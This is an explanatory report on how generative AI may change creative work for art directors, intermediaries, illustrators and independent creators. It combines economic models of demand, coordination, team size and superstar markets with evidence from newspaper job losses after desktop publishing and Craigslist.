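# How Generative AI May Reshape Creative Work: Art Directors, Intermediaries and Independent Creators

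## What is being predicted, and the roles and markets it concerns

Generative AI is software that produces images, video, music, text or computer code, usually from a written description. Since image generators reached the general public in 2022, illustrators, film-makers, musicians and game developers have used it, refused to use it and argued about how it will affect their trades. A recurring forecast is that AI will reduce the number of people working between an idea and its audience, and let one person or a small team make what once took a studio.

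The intermediaries in creative work are art directors, agencies, agents, publishers, record labels, distributors and platforms. An art director decides how a work should look and directs the people who make it, often without drawing anything. Some intermediaries are also gatekeepers, who decide which works get made or reach the public. Production workers, such as illustrators, animators and editors, make the work. An independent creator makes and sells work without being employed by a studio, publisher or label.

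The forecast bundles together four claims:

- Intermediary jobs shrink.
- Production jobs shrink.
- Independents reach studio-scale output, that is, work of a length, finish or volume that formerly needed a staffed studio.
- Independents earn more, or find larger audiences.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. The Chinese feature film *Sanxingdui*, in which AI generated every image, is an early example of output without matching income. *首部AI电影进院线* (李, 2026), in the business magazine *Caijing*, reports the producer's statement that the film cost on the order of ten million yuan and would have cost at least 300 million by conventional methods. A few dozen people made it. It opened on 23 October 2026 and had taken 1.678 million yuan by 2 November. The saving on production did not bring a large audience. Bona, the company behind it, is an established film group, so the film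 does not test what independents can do.

### Who argues for the forecast and who disputes it

The best-known version of the economic argument comes from Doug Shapiro, a consultant who used to run corporate strategy at WarnerMedia, according to Fortune (2026). In *What If All Media is Marketing?*, Shapiro asks what happens if AI cuts the cost of creating content over the next five to ten years as much as the internet cut the cost of distributing it. Digital distribution bankrupted record shops and video-rental chains, while labels and film studios, further up the chain, felt it only indirectly through lower revenue. Shapiro concludes that the part of an industry that is disrupted directly suffers most, and this time that part is creation. He then expects a sequence he has seen in other markets, in which supply grows enormously, buyers become more sensitive to price, prices fall towards the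 cost of one more copy, and profit moves to whatever is still scarce, such as concerts, merchandise and fan communities.

Shapiro poses this as a conditional and notes that nobody yet knows how good the technology will get, what audiences will accept or how courts will rule. He is also less optimistic about independents than people who cite him tend to assume, writing that "most content won't be profitable". He therefore supports the claim about studio-scale output but undercuts the claim about income, unless the creator has something else to sell. He notes that the biggest YouTubers and podcasters already make more from snacks, courses and live events than from their programmes. By his own rule, the heaviest losses should fall on companies that make content, so his argument is an odd basis for predicting that middlemen will disappear.

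The prediction that intermediaries will decline is older than generative AI. In *The erosion in the paid media pyramid* (2011), the marketing writer Seth Godin pointed out that nearly everyone in the media industry reproduces, distributes, markets or sells copies of what a few others created. He expected this work to erode once an extra copy cost nothing, and the creators to stay.

More recently, the practitioners Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) argued in *Dream Machine* that creative work is moving from the age of the "How", the skill of drawing, lighting or editing, to the age of the "Why", meaning taste and intent. They say a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work whose surface quality "sits on a continuum with" that of a full studio in 2020, which is a weaker claim than equality. Woodbridge runs a studio of about fifty people that uses generative AI tools daily. If taste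 does keep its market value, good art directors should do fairly well.

Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, disputes the claim about output. "You can't really depend on AI too much," he said in June 2025, and he described film and television of high production value as expensive and becoming more so (Fortune, 2025). His remarks predate all the video models described below, and his point about cost now looks weaker than it did. Shapiro's *Why Ben Affleck is Probably Wrong*, a reply to the actor and director, addresses this kind of scepticism. It argues that "above the line" costs, roughly the stars, writers, director and producers, make up less than 20% of most budgets, so AI can cut costs drastically without replacing any actors. Shapiro expected animation costs to fall by about 90%.

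The scholars Petre and Ticona object on different grounds. Artists have long needed connections, and often family money, to get through the badly paid first years. Petre and Ticona argue that AI may worsen this inequality if it removes the entry-level jobs in which newcomers make contacts and earn a modest living. Cheap tools would then not open creative careers to everyone, even if software prices fell further. This concern bears directly on whether independents will earn more.

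### One poster, from brief to station wall

In a hypothetical but ordinary job, a railway company wants to sell cheap summer tickets to the coast. Its marketing manager, the client, writes a brief covering the poster's audience, required content, budget and deadline. An account manager at an advertising agency takes the brief, argues over the parts the budget won't cover, and turns the rest into a schedule.

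The art director decides that the poster should be a flat, 1930s-style seascape rather than a photograph of a happy family. She looks through portfolios, hires a freelance illustrator and asks for three rough sketches. She rejects two and asks for a new version of the third, with a lower horizon to make room for the headline. The illustrator draws the finished picture. A retoucher corrects the colours for print and extends the sky to fit a wide billboard. The account manager shows the result to the client, who wants the train bigger, and the request goes back to the illustrator. Meanwhile, a media buyer has negotiated for sites at forty stations and sends over the sizes and deadlines, and then the poster goes up.

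Besides drawing and retouching, the work in this story involves judgement and coordination. Judgement means choosing what is good, such as the seascape over the photograph or one sketch over two others. Coordination means getting several people to make it, through the briefs, the schedule, the contract and the message about the train. The account manager mostly coordinates. The art director does both, sometimes in the same phone call, so her job title is a poor guide to how exposed she is to AI. The illustrator also exercises judgement in every line, but nobody bills for it separately.

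An image generator could change these jobs in three ways, depending on who uses it. If the art director uses it in place of the illustrator and retoucher, she no longer briefs anyone and instead chooses from perhaps sixty candidate pictures. The production jobs disappear, while her job remains but involves less coordination and more judgement. If the illustrator uses it to work fast enough to serve the railway directly, he gains at the agency's expense. If the marketing manager generates the pictures herself and likes them, everyone else loses except the media buyer. Which outcome dominates depends on what clients were paying for.

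Ars Thanea, a commercial image studio with an obvious interest in the argument, says clients are buying confidence that a team knows how to get from concept to result, and that the picture is only the visible part. That is plausible for a car launch but less so for a routine rail poster, and illustrators themselves think routine work is in danger. Rachel Hill, who heads Britain's Association of Illustrators, told the website BrainFacts that members fear for their "bread and butter" commissions (*How Will AI Affect the Arts?*).

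AI won't necessarily reduce the need for coordination. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation* (2026) describes the boundaries between directors, effects artists, editors and animators in film as blurring, because the tools let each do some of the others' work. That should mean fewer handovers. But the economist Makridis, who studies artists' labour markets, sees creative work becoming more iterative and producing more output, and says demands on time and coordination may grow before pay adjusts.

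### What the tools can do in late 2026

A usable draft of a still image now takes seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products and says a low-quality draft can take as little as six seconds. For agencies, the most important improvement is probably that the model keeps characters, products and brand details consistent from one edit to the next, so they can enlarge an object at a client's request without otherwise changing it.

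Video models generate short clips. Google's November model makes 15-second clips at a price 30% lower than before, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), and users can revise a clip over several turns of conversation (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Later that month the Chinese company Sand.ai released a model that generates 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one go. *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2* (罗, 2026) reported that it immediately took first place in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's Sora 2, which set off much of the argument in the autumn of 2025, has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

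AI video models vary more in price than in quality. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks them by blind votes between pairs of clips. In late October, two models had identical scores, but one cost $2.55 per minute of video and the other $34.12. At those prices, ninety minutes of footage would cost about $230 or about $3,070 if every clip came out right the first time.

Chinese creators complain that a character's face changes between shots, that shop signs turn to gibberish, and that retries use up the budget; testing just a few clips cost 100 yuan, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison from November. These problems are worse in longer films, because one bad shot spoils the shots built on it. Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presents a partial remedy in which several AI agents share the work of making a long video and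 keep it consistent. This approach attempts to automate coordination as well as producing images.

Music tools have moved from producing whole songs to editing them. With Suno v6, released in September, a user can rework one section or swap a line of lyrics without regenerating the track, and can prompt with text, audio, images or video (ArtistDirect, *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs*, 2026). In *Introducing v6* (2026), Suno's chief executive, Shulman, promises that the models will "open up revenue opportunities across the music ecosystem". Under the licensing deals behind the models, Suno pays part of its revenue to partner labels, including Warner and BMG, which gives these intermediaries a new source of income. The labels will decide how to share it with artists, according to ArtistDirect.

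Text and coding models, which were not built for video, can now also produce finished videos. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to make promotional films. The model writes code for the animation, finds material and adds a voice-over, and in one case this cost two dollars. Changing a shot then means editing a few lines of code, which suits commercial work with many captions and charts. GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and Unreal Engine, the standard 3D programs of small studios. When the YouTuber Nate Herk gave it a single open-ended instruction, it researched, scripted, narrated and edited a video that was ready to publish.

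### Three features of creative markets

Whether any of this changes who earns what depends on how creative goods sell. The first copy is expensive and the rest are nearly free. If the first copy costs F, each further copy costs c, and n copies are sold, the average cost per copy is F/n + c. The internet pushed c close to zero and, if Shapiro is right, AI is now doing the same to F. But the average cost still depends heavily on n. *Sanxingdui* had drawn about 57,000 viewers by 2 November, at roughly 29 yuan a ticket. Even if the film cost only ten million yuan to make, that is about 175 yuan per viewer. With six million viewers, it would have been under two yuan.

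Success is also very hard to predict, even for people with money at stake. Before *Sanxingdui* opened, Bona's shares rose by the maximum the exchange allows on three separate days, as 李 reported. On the first trading day after the opening weekend, they fell by the maximum. Works can also succeed unexpectedly. Shapiro (2026), in *What If AI Becomes the New Discovery Layer?*, recalls that the legal drama *Suits* ended on American cable in 2019 with about a million viewers an episode, far outside the year's top hundred programmes. Netflix picked it up in 2023, and it became one of the biggest streaming hits of that year. Publishers, labels and studios manage this uncertainty by backing many works and letting the few successes pay for the failures. Gatekeepers exist partly because somebody has to finance expensive first copies without knowing which will sell. When first copies get cheap, creators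 can take more of that risk themselves.

Finally, earnings and attention collect in a few hits, while a very long tail of works has almost no audience. 37maru's *Discovery Over Creation* repeats a count of about 160 million songs in the world's catalogue, of which 38 million had no streams and 67 million had fewer than ten. The count is second-hand and covers only the bottom of the market, but it suggests that about a quarter of all songs had no listeners when recording and releasing a song was already cheap. In such a market, the total that independents earn can rise because a few hundred of them do extremely well, while the typical independent earns no more than before.

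## Economic theory: who gains when making creative work gets cheaper

When AI makes drawing and retouching cheaper, each poster takes fewer hours of work, but clients may order more posters. The number of jobs grows or shrinks depending on which effect is larger. For commissioned work, where a client pays for each project, fairly simple arithmetic is enough to find the point at which the two effects cancel out. Works that creators sell to an audience, such as novels and films, need a different model because most of them fail.

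### Hours per project and number of projects

Suppose a project takes d hours of direction, which is the art director's work, and e hours of production. Everyone earns the same wage, so hours can stand in for money, and a project costs c = d + e. (Here c is the cost of a whole project, not of one extra copy.) Competition keeps prices equal to costs. The number of projects clients order is

Q = A·c^(−ε)

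where A sets the size of the market and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by one per cent.

Let direction take 5 hours and production 20, so that a project costs 25. AI then cuts production to 2 hours and leaves direction alone. The cost falls to 7, and orders grow by a factor of (25/7)^ε, or about 3.57^ε. For a market that began with 100 projects, the hours come out like this:

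| | Projects | Direction hours | Production hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| After, ε = 0.5 | 189 | 945 | 378 | 1,323 |
| After, ε = 1 | 357 | 1,786 | 714 | 2,500 |
| After, ε = 1.5 | 675 | 3,375 | 1,350 | 4,725 |
| After, ε = 2 | 1,276 | 6,378 | 2,551 | 8,929 |

Each project now needs a tenth of the production hours, so total production hours grow only if orders rise more than tenfold, which requires ε above about 1.81. Direction still takes five hours a project, so direction hours grow at any positive ε. Total hours for both kinds of work equal total spending, A·c^(1−ε), and grow only if ε is above 1. On this arithmetic, art directors gain from cheaper production even if demand responds weakly, while illustrators gain only if it responds very strongly, which is nearly the opposite of the forecast.

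The threshold of 1 for total hours is a standard result. Imas illustrates it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If customers buy far more at the lower price, the firm hires more workers.

Elasticity changes over time, though. Bessen (2019), in *AI and Jobs*, attributes the long rise and later fall of employment in textiles, steel and cars to demand that was highly elastic at first and then became inelastic. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes and wanted more. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full wardrobes, so further price cuts increased cloth sales much less. Similarly,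 lower prices may lead a café that has never commissioned a drawing to start buying them, but a railway that already advertises at forty stations would probably buy few more.

The results also depend on agencies passing their savings on. If they hold the price at 25, orders stay the same and production hours fall by 90%. Direction may also take longer. If looking through sixty candidate pictures raises it from five hours to eight, the project costs 10, and production hours grow only if ε is above about 2.5.

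### Art direction without art directors

The five hours of direction in the railway poster example might consist of two hours of judgement and three of coordination. If the person who chooses the picture also makes it, nobody needs a brief and the coordination disappears. The project then takes two hours of judgement and two of production, so its cost falls from 25 to 4 and orders grow by a factor of 6.25^ε. Total hours of judgement exceed the old total for all direction when 2 × 6.25^ε is greater than 5, which requires ε above 0.5.

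With ε at 1, the market grows from 100 projects to 625. These take 1,250 hours of judgement, compared with 500 hours of direction before. But art directors may supply none of those hours if illustrators work directly for clients or clients generate their own pictures. The separate job of art director can therefore shrink or even disappear, even as the amount of art direction more than doubles.

Some clients will presumably still use a team, at 7 hours a project instead of 4, if they value what it adds. Direction has risen from a fifth of a team's cost to five-sevenths, so art directors can keep the same amount of work with a much smaller share of the market. With ε at 1, total spending stays equivalent to 2,500 hours of work. If teams keep 28% of that spending, art directors keep their original 500 hours, although they would hear mainly about the clients who left. That 28% pays for 100 team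 projects, and the rest pays for 450 projects that people make alone.

The art director's two hours of judgement may also be at risk. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume that such tools replace skill in carrying out a task, but treat them as complements to judgement only in some cases. A tool that picked the best of its own sixty pictures would take over part of the art director's judgement. Woodbridge and O'Hare's prediction that value will move from craft to taste therefore depends on how much judgement future tools take over.

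### Coordination costs and the size of teams

The three hours of coordination matter so much because economists have long explained firms by the cost of coordinating people. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone works under a boss when, in theory, prices alone could direct production. He answered that using the market has its own costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract and agrees to follow directions within limits. This suits a buyer who can't specify in advance what she will want, a problem Coase thought mattered more for labour than for goods. The art director had this problem, since she only found out that she wanted a lower horizon when she saw the sketch.

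An image generator lets an art director change her mind about an image forty times without contracting an illustrator. This weakens one of Coase's reasons for keeping illustrators on staff and, for a small client, one reason to hire an agency at all. It doesn't remove the need to contract for advertising space on forty station walls. In Coase's account, a firm shrinks when its head stops organising a transaction internally, so an agency could plausibly lose its production department and keep its media buyers.

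Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, turned the trade-off into a theory of team size. Specialists are more productive than people who do everything, but a larger team costs more to coordinate because members shirk, misunderstand one another or hold one another up. A team is the best size when the gain from one more specialist equals the added coordination cost. If specialising brings no gain, the best team is one person. A team in this theory can span several firms, so it could be an agency and its freelancers as well as a studio.

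AI could make teams larger or smaller. As an illustration, suppose that in a team of n people, specialising adds 10√n to each member's output and coordination subtracts n. Output per member is then highest in a team of 25. If AI lets generalists do almost as well as specialists, so that specialising adds only 4√n, the best team size falls to four. If AI instead halves the output lost to coordination, the best size rises to 100. With both changes, it is 16. AI project-management tools would therefore probably favour studios, contrary to what some people expect, because easier coordination makes large teams more worthwhile.

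Becker and Murphy also expected growing knowledge to favour specialists, and the history of medicine supports this. They note that probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time they wrote. The forecast about independents holds only if generative AI breaks this pattern by making up for skills its users never acquired.

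More recent models examine how firms divide work into jobs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), splitting a job between two people lowers the wage bill because neither needs all the skills, but it adds a hand-off cost because whoever receives the half-finished work has to find out what the other person did and why. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, by the economist Joshua Gans, shows that AI may lead firms to redraw jobs without automating anything, if it reduces the context lost between people. It also shows that when a task is automated, the less expert role that used to perform it can disappear while the top job survives. In an agency, the art director might stay while the junior designer's job disappears, which is the loss of entry-level work that worries Petre and Ticona.

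*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teams of AI agents. If doubling the workers and machines doubles the output, coordination makes no difference and the ordinary task model holds. Otherwise, an advantage in coordination can make up for weaker skill at individual tasks, so a group of agents that draws less well than the illustrator could still undercut a human team. People can also remain employed when AI is better at every task, if their labor is cheap enough relative to the machines.

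### When one task leaves a job

Garicano, Li and Wu write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets "price jobs, not tasks". What happens to an occupation therefore depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks that AI can do from the rest. Notes on a talk by Garicano, published by Princeton, list three things that hold a job together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. The main example is radiologists, who are now among the best-paid medical specialists, with record hiring, although Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them. An art director's job looks fairly strongly bundled in a large campaign, where rejecting one sketch teaches her how to brief the next, but weakly bundled when the task is to resize a banner advertisement.

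Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) analyse jobs in which output is the product of the quality of each task, so one bad part spoils the whole. Suppose a worker has five tasks and five hours, gives each task an hour and achieves a quality of 1 on each. Her output is 1. If a machine takes over two tasks, she can spend her five hours on the other three, and her quality on each rises to 5/3. Output is now (5/3)³ × θ², where θ is the machine's quality on its two tasks. This is higher than before if θ is above about 0.46, so the machine can be less than half as good as she was at those tasks and still raise output. The example favours automation because it assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to time, whereas extra time on a task eventually adds less.

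Exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, miss this effect because they add tasks together. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters. If AI automates one task out of twenty, the employer still needs a person for the other nineteen, but automating the only task in a job saves the whole wage. Employers therefore have more reason to invest in automating a narrow job such as retouching than a much broader one such as art direction.

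Pay and employment need not move in the same direction. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans draws on work by the economists Autor and Thompson to explain why. If software removes the easy part of a job, fewer people qualify for what remains, and those who do can earn more. If it removes the difficult part, more people qualify, and wages may fall even as employment rises. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied the freelance marketplace Upwork and found that price came to matter more, and workers' skills and experience less, in the categories more exposed to AI.

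*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a harsher model in which AI meets all the demand for cheap work at roughly the cost of running it, human creators move to expensive, complex work, and the middle tier disappears. The higher the quality AI can reach, the less work is left for people, and the tools of late 2026 are well above the bottom of the quality range.

### When nobody can predict the hits

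A client pays for a poster whether or not it sells any tickets, but a novelist or film-maker who sells to an audience has no guarantee of payment. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, explain why cheaper production can do more good in such markets than one might expect.

In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, an investor forecasts a work's revenue with some error and releases it if the forecast exceeds the cost of entry. If forecasts were perfect and that cost fell from T to T′, every additional work would earn between T′ and T, less than anything already on sale. Because forecasts are poor, some works that investors would previously have rejected become hits. Aguiar and Waldfogel compare this to taking more draws from an urn. Even with data on artists' past sales and record labels, their preferred forecast explained only about a third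 of the variation in how much American listeners liked new songs.

Using digital sales data from 2011, they estimated that tripling the number of new songs was worth nearly twenty times as much to listeners as it would have been if investors had known in advance what would sell. The multiple depends heavily on how unpredictable success is, and it measures the benefit to listeners, not musicians' income.

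More hits do not necessarily bring in more money, as a hypothetical example shows. At first, 100 projects cost 40,000 each, and each has a 5% chance of earning 1,000,000 and otherwise earns nothing. AI then cuts the cost to 5,000 and brings in 1,000 projects, each with only a 1% chance because many of the newcomers are less promising. Total audience spending may grow with the number of hits or stay at 5 million.

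| | Before AI | After AI, spending grows | After AI, spending fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected hits | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue per hit | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Total revenue | 5 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Total cost | 4 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Expected profit per project | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The number of hits doubles, although each project's chance of being one falls from 5% to 1%. Someone with 40,000 to spend can also make eight works instead of one, if she has the time, which raises her chance of at least one hit from 5% to about 7.7%. She still has a 92% chance of having none, so there is still a case for publishers and labels that pool the risk, even when production is cheap.

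If spending is fixed at S and each project costs F, new projects are profitable on average until there are S/F of them. That limit was 125 projects at the old cost and is 1,000 at the new one. At 1,000 projects, the expected profit is zero, and creators as a group spend everything they earn on making the works. An extra project takes all its revenue from works already on sale, but its maker has no reason to take that loss into account. When this drives existing makers or works out of the market, economists call it crowding out.

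Entry also reduces profits when spending grows. In the middle case above, ten times as many projects brought in twice as much money. If spending keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in projects, newcomers can expect to cover their costs until there are about 2,700 projects, when average profit returns to zero. The profit of 5,000 per project is therefore temporary unless something limits entry, such as talent, reputation or the patience needed to finish a novel.

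Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, reaches the same conclusion for software made with AI. Human attention is finite, so as the number of producers grows, each earns less on average and earnings become more concentrated. Catovic, who works in the industry, presents the paper as a synthesis of established theory rather than a new discovery. For books, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that AI titles displaced revenue through their volume, without competing on quality.

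### Stars and the cost of being found

In the example, every hit earned the same amount. Real hits earn vastly different amounts, and economists disagree about why. In his 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars", Sherwin Rosen started from the fact that a performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost. Two singers of nearly equal ability might each fill a 500-seat concert hall. Once both make recordings, most listeners can buy the better singer's, so being almost as good doesn't help the other much. If a singer's audience were proportional to quality raised to the tenth power, a singer who was 10% better would have about 2.6 times the audience.

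Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, but that the gap in talent is much smaller than the gap in success. In Adler's theory, described in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), stars need not be more talented at all. People enjoy an artist more as they learn about her and discuss her with others, so they gain by following someone their friends already know. A small early lead, perhaps due to luck, can then keep growing.

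If Rosen is right, AI tools that bring everyone closer to the same quality should narrow the income gap between stars and the rest. Under Adler's theory, the gap can persist even when every work is equally good, in which case the tools would spread the ability to make a film much more evenly than the income from films.

People have to find a work before they can prefer it. A viewer who samples ten works at random has a 10% chance of coming across any particular one when there are 100, and a 1% chance when there are 1,000. Creators respond by paying for promotion. If a work costs 40,000 to make and 35,000 to promote, cutting the production cost by seven-eighths, to 5,000, lowers the total cost by less than half, from 75,000 to 40,000.

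Whoever controls the viewer's shortlist can also take much of the saving. In the case with growing spending, a platform could charge creators nearly 5,000 a project for a prominent place, and many would still find it worthwhile. Independents would then make the hits while an intermediary collected the profit. This fits Shapiro's expectation that profit moves to whatever stays scarce, though a platform that ranks works by software may employ very few people. Works may not become this hard to find. Aguiar and Waldfogel expected a tripling of new music to make music harder to discover, yet independent labels and new artists took a growing share of the best-sellers. The result could be different with a much larger increase in AI works.

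### Predictions for the four claims

| Model | Intermediary jobs | Production jobs | Studio-scale output by independents | Independents' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model with separate jobs | Direction grows at any positive ε | Shrink unless ε exceeds about 1.81 | No prediction | No prediction, since the wage is fixed |
| Coordination costs | Shrink if one person can do the work; may grow if teams get cheaper to run | Specialists lose work to generalists | More common if specialising brings less gain | Depends on demand |
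| Unpredictable success | Less need to select works, but pooling risk still pays | More people make works | More attempts and more hits | Total rises if spending grows; average profit falls towards zero with free entry |
| Superstars and search | Promotion and recommendation matter more | No clear prediction | Possible, but most works go unseen | A few do very well and most gain little |

The task model with separate jobs and the coordination model differ most clearly in who supplies the judgement. Payroll records for art directors would miss the hours that an illustrator or a client now spends choosing pictures. Researchers would need everyone involved in a project, including the client, to keep time diaries that separate judgement, coordination and production before and after a team adopts AI. Gans asks for similar data, along with job advertisements that show new roles and measures of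 the quality of the remaining tasks. Collecting data this detailed would take a large effort, and Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" for real-time economic data, according to The Argument.

Dilution is a fall in earnings per work that happens when the number of works grows faster than total audience spending, so researchers need data on both to test for it. To test Rosen's and Adler's theories, they need an experiment that compares sales with ratings from people who don't know who made a work or how popular it is. If sales follow those ratings closely, talent explains more of the gap in sales. If works with equal ratings sell very differently, shared attention or promotion probably explains more, and records of promotion costs would help separate the two.

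Income figures are easy to misread unless they show the full distribution after costs. In the case where spending grows, average revenue per project falls from 50,000 to 10,000, even though total profit rises fivefold. The typical project has no revenue before or after AI, but its loss falls from 40,000 to 5,000.

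## Newspapers and the web: which jobs disappeared and which grew

American newspapers have gone through two digital disruptions. From the mid-1980s, desktop publishing made pages cheaper to produce, while papers kept their readers and advertisers. From the late 1990s, the web made distribution nearly free and drew the advertisers away. Employment at newspaper publishers fell only slightly between 1987 and 2000, from 480,300 to 459,000, but then collapsed to 82,200 by 2025, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics data in FRED's *Employment for Information*.

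### Desktop publishing

In the early 1980s, producing a newspaper page took several kinds of workers. A typesetter ran the story through a phototypesetting machine, which printed the text on long strips of photographic paper. A proofreader marked the errors, and the typesetter reset the faulty lines. A paste-up artist then cut up the strips, waxed the backs and stuck them to a board, following a layout sketched by an editor or designer. If the story ran four lines over, the paste-up artist cut lines from the end or went to find an editor. Prepress workers photographed the finished board, added the pictures as patterns of dots, and made a metal plate for the press.

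Page make-up programs such as PageMaker (1985) and QuarkXPress (1987) put most of these steps on one screen. A designer could pour the text into columns, see that it ran over, trim it and send the page to a machine that produced film or, later, the plate itself. She no longer had to explain the layout to anyone. An art director who generates a picture herself avoids the same kind of coordination. In *Ultra process*, Walters (2025) recalls teaching experienced writers, editors and designers to use these systems in the 1990s, as old jobs disappeared and roles changed.

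Job counts comparable with today's begin around 2000, when the change was well under way. Newspapers still had 13,890 prepress workers and 6,530 desktop publishers, who laid out pages on computers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Together they outnumbered graphic designers by nearly two to one. By May 2023, the Bureau counted only 820 prepress workers and 640 desktop publishers at newspapers, and designers outnumbered the two groups combined by more than two to one.

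The shrinking of newspapers explains only part of the fall in prepress jobs. If these jobs had fallen at the same rate as total newspaper employment, about 3,100 would have remained. Some of the work also moved to outside printers, whose staff are counted in another industry, because many papers closed their own presses.

Specialist jobs created by AI may not last. Page make-up software created the job of desktop publisher, but newspapers cut 90% of these jobs in 23 years, presumably because designers and editors could use the software themselves.

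### What classified ads paid for

In 2000, US newspapers took in $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from sales and subscriptions (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021, *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*). Classified ads, the short notices about cars, flats and jobs, supplied 40% of the advertising money, or roughly $20 billion. That was about a third of what newspapers earned from advertising and readers combined.

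A landlord who paid for a three-line newspaper ad for a flat also helped pay for a reporter at the council meeting, whether or not he cared about the council. Once he could advertise more cheaply elsewhere, he stopped buying ads in the paper. The paper lost his money but still had to pay the reporter.

Losing classified revenue could start a cycle of cuts. A newspaper with less revenue cuts staff and covers less, so some readers stop buying it. Other advertisers, who pay to reach those readers, then offer less for space, and the newspaper has to cut again. It could save a typesetter's wages without losing readers, but losing classified revenue left it with less to spend on the product.

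### Two studies of Craigslist

Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, opened in San Francisco in 1995 and began spreading to other American cities in 2000. It published no news and sold no display advertising, so it took classified revenue from newspapers without affecting the rest of their market, at least at first. Because it also reached different cities in different years, economists could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. For example, if papers in cities with Craigslist cut three jobs each while similar papers elsewhere cut one, the estimated effect is a loss of two jobs per paper.

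Seamans and Zhu (2011), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, also separated newspapers that employed a classified ads manager, a sign that they relied heavily on those ads, from newspapers that didn't. After Craigslist arrived, those with a manager cut their classified rates by 20.7%, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. Craigslist's arrival also reduced circulation by 4.4% and display advertising rates by 3.1%, and raised subscription prices by 3.3%.

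Seamans and Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers' annual advertising revenue was $23 billion lower in 2010 than in 2000, so Craigslist can't have been the main reason for the industry's decline. It still provides a clean test of what happens when a newspaper loses revenue.

Djourelova, Durante and Martin followed more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010, using yearbooks that listed staff by name and job title. About 45% of the papers still had no local Craigslist by 2010, and these were the main comparison group. Craigslist went first to large places with good internet access, so the researchers adjusted for population and the number of internet providers. After that adjustment, they found no link between when Craigslist arrived and the size or circulation of the local papers, and no sign that staffing had started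 to diverge before it arrived.

Craigslist's arrival made newspapers smaller but did not measurably change the number of newspapers in a county. The average paper cut 1.2 of the roughly 21 jobs listed for it in the yearbooks, or about 6%. Papers with classified-ad managers accounted for the decline, cutting about 14% of their listed jobs. Within that group, advertising management lost 23% of its positions, news executives and editors about 9%, and other staff, mostly in production and technology, 7%. Editorial staff did slightly worse than production staff, but the yearbooks listed mainly managers and editors and left out most of the people who ran the presses.

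Newspapers cut political editors but made no measurable cuts to sports or entertainment editors. They printed as many pages as before, so the remaining editors probably had more work. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports that mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%. The 2021 draft reported a fall of about 30% in mentions of local representatives and candidates at newspapers that relied on classifieds. The two figures cover different groups of newspapers, and the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

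Circulation per person fell by about 4% at papers that relied on classifieds. The loss came from people who were likely to read the general news, rather than those most likely to read classifieds, which suggests that readers did not leave because the used-car ads had gone. Martin told Butts that readers "weren't subscribing in order to look for used cars". *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025), the published version of the study, likewise found that readership fell most among people with a strong interest in politics.

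Djourelova and her colleagues found no significant change in subscription prices, whereas Seamans and Zhu found a rise. If prices did rise, they might explain part of the lost circulation. But both studies found that the loss of classified advertising led newspapers to lose readers.

### Jobs by occupation, 2000 to 2023

The Craigslist studies isolate one cause, while the Bureau's counts by occupation reflect everything that affected newspapers over 23 years, including the recession of 2008 and 2009. The last two rows of the table come from the Pew Research Center, which counts reporters, editors, photographers and videographers together as newsroom employees.

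| | Start year | Jobs | End year | Jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All newspaper jobs | 2000 | 444,310 | 2023 | 98,960 | −78% |
| Art directors | 2000 | 580 | 2023 | 450 | −22% |
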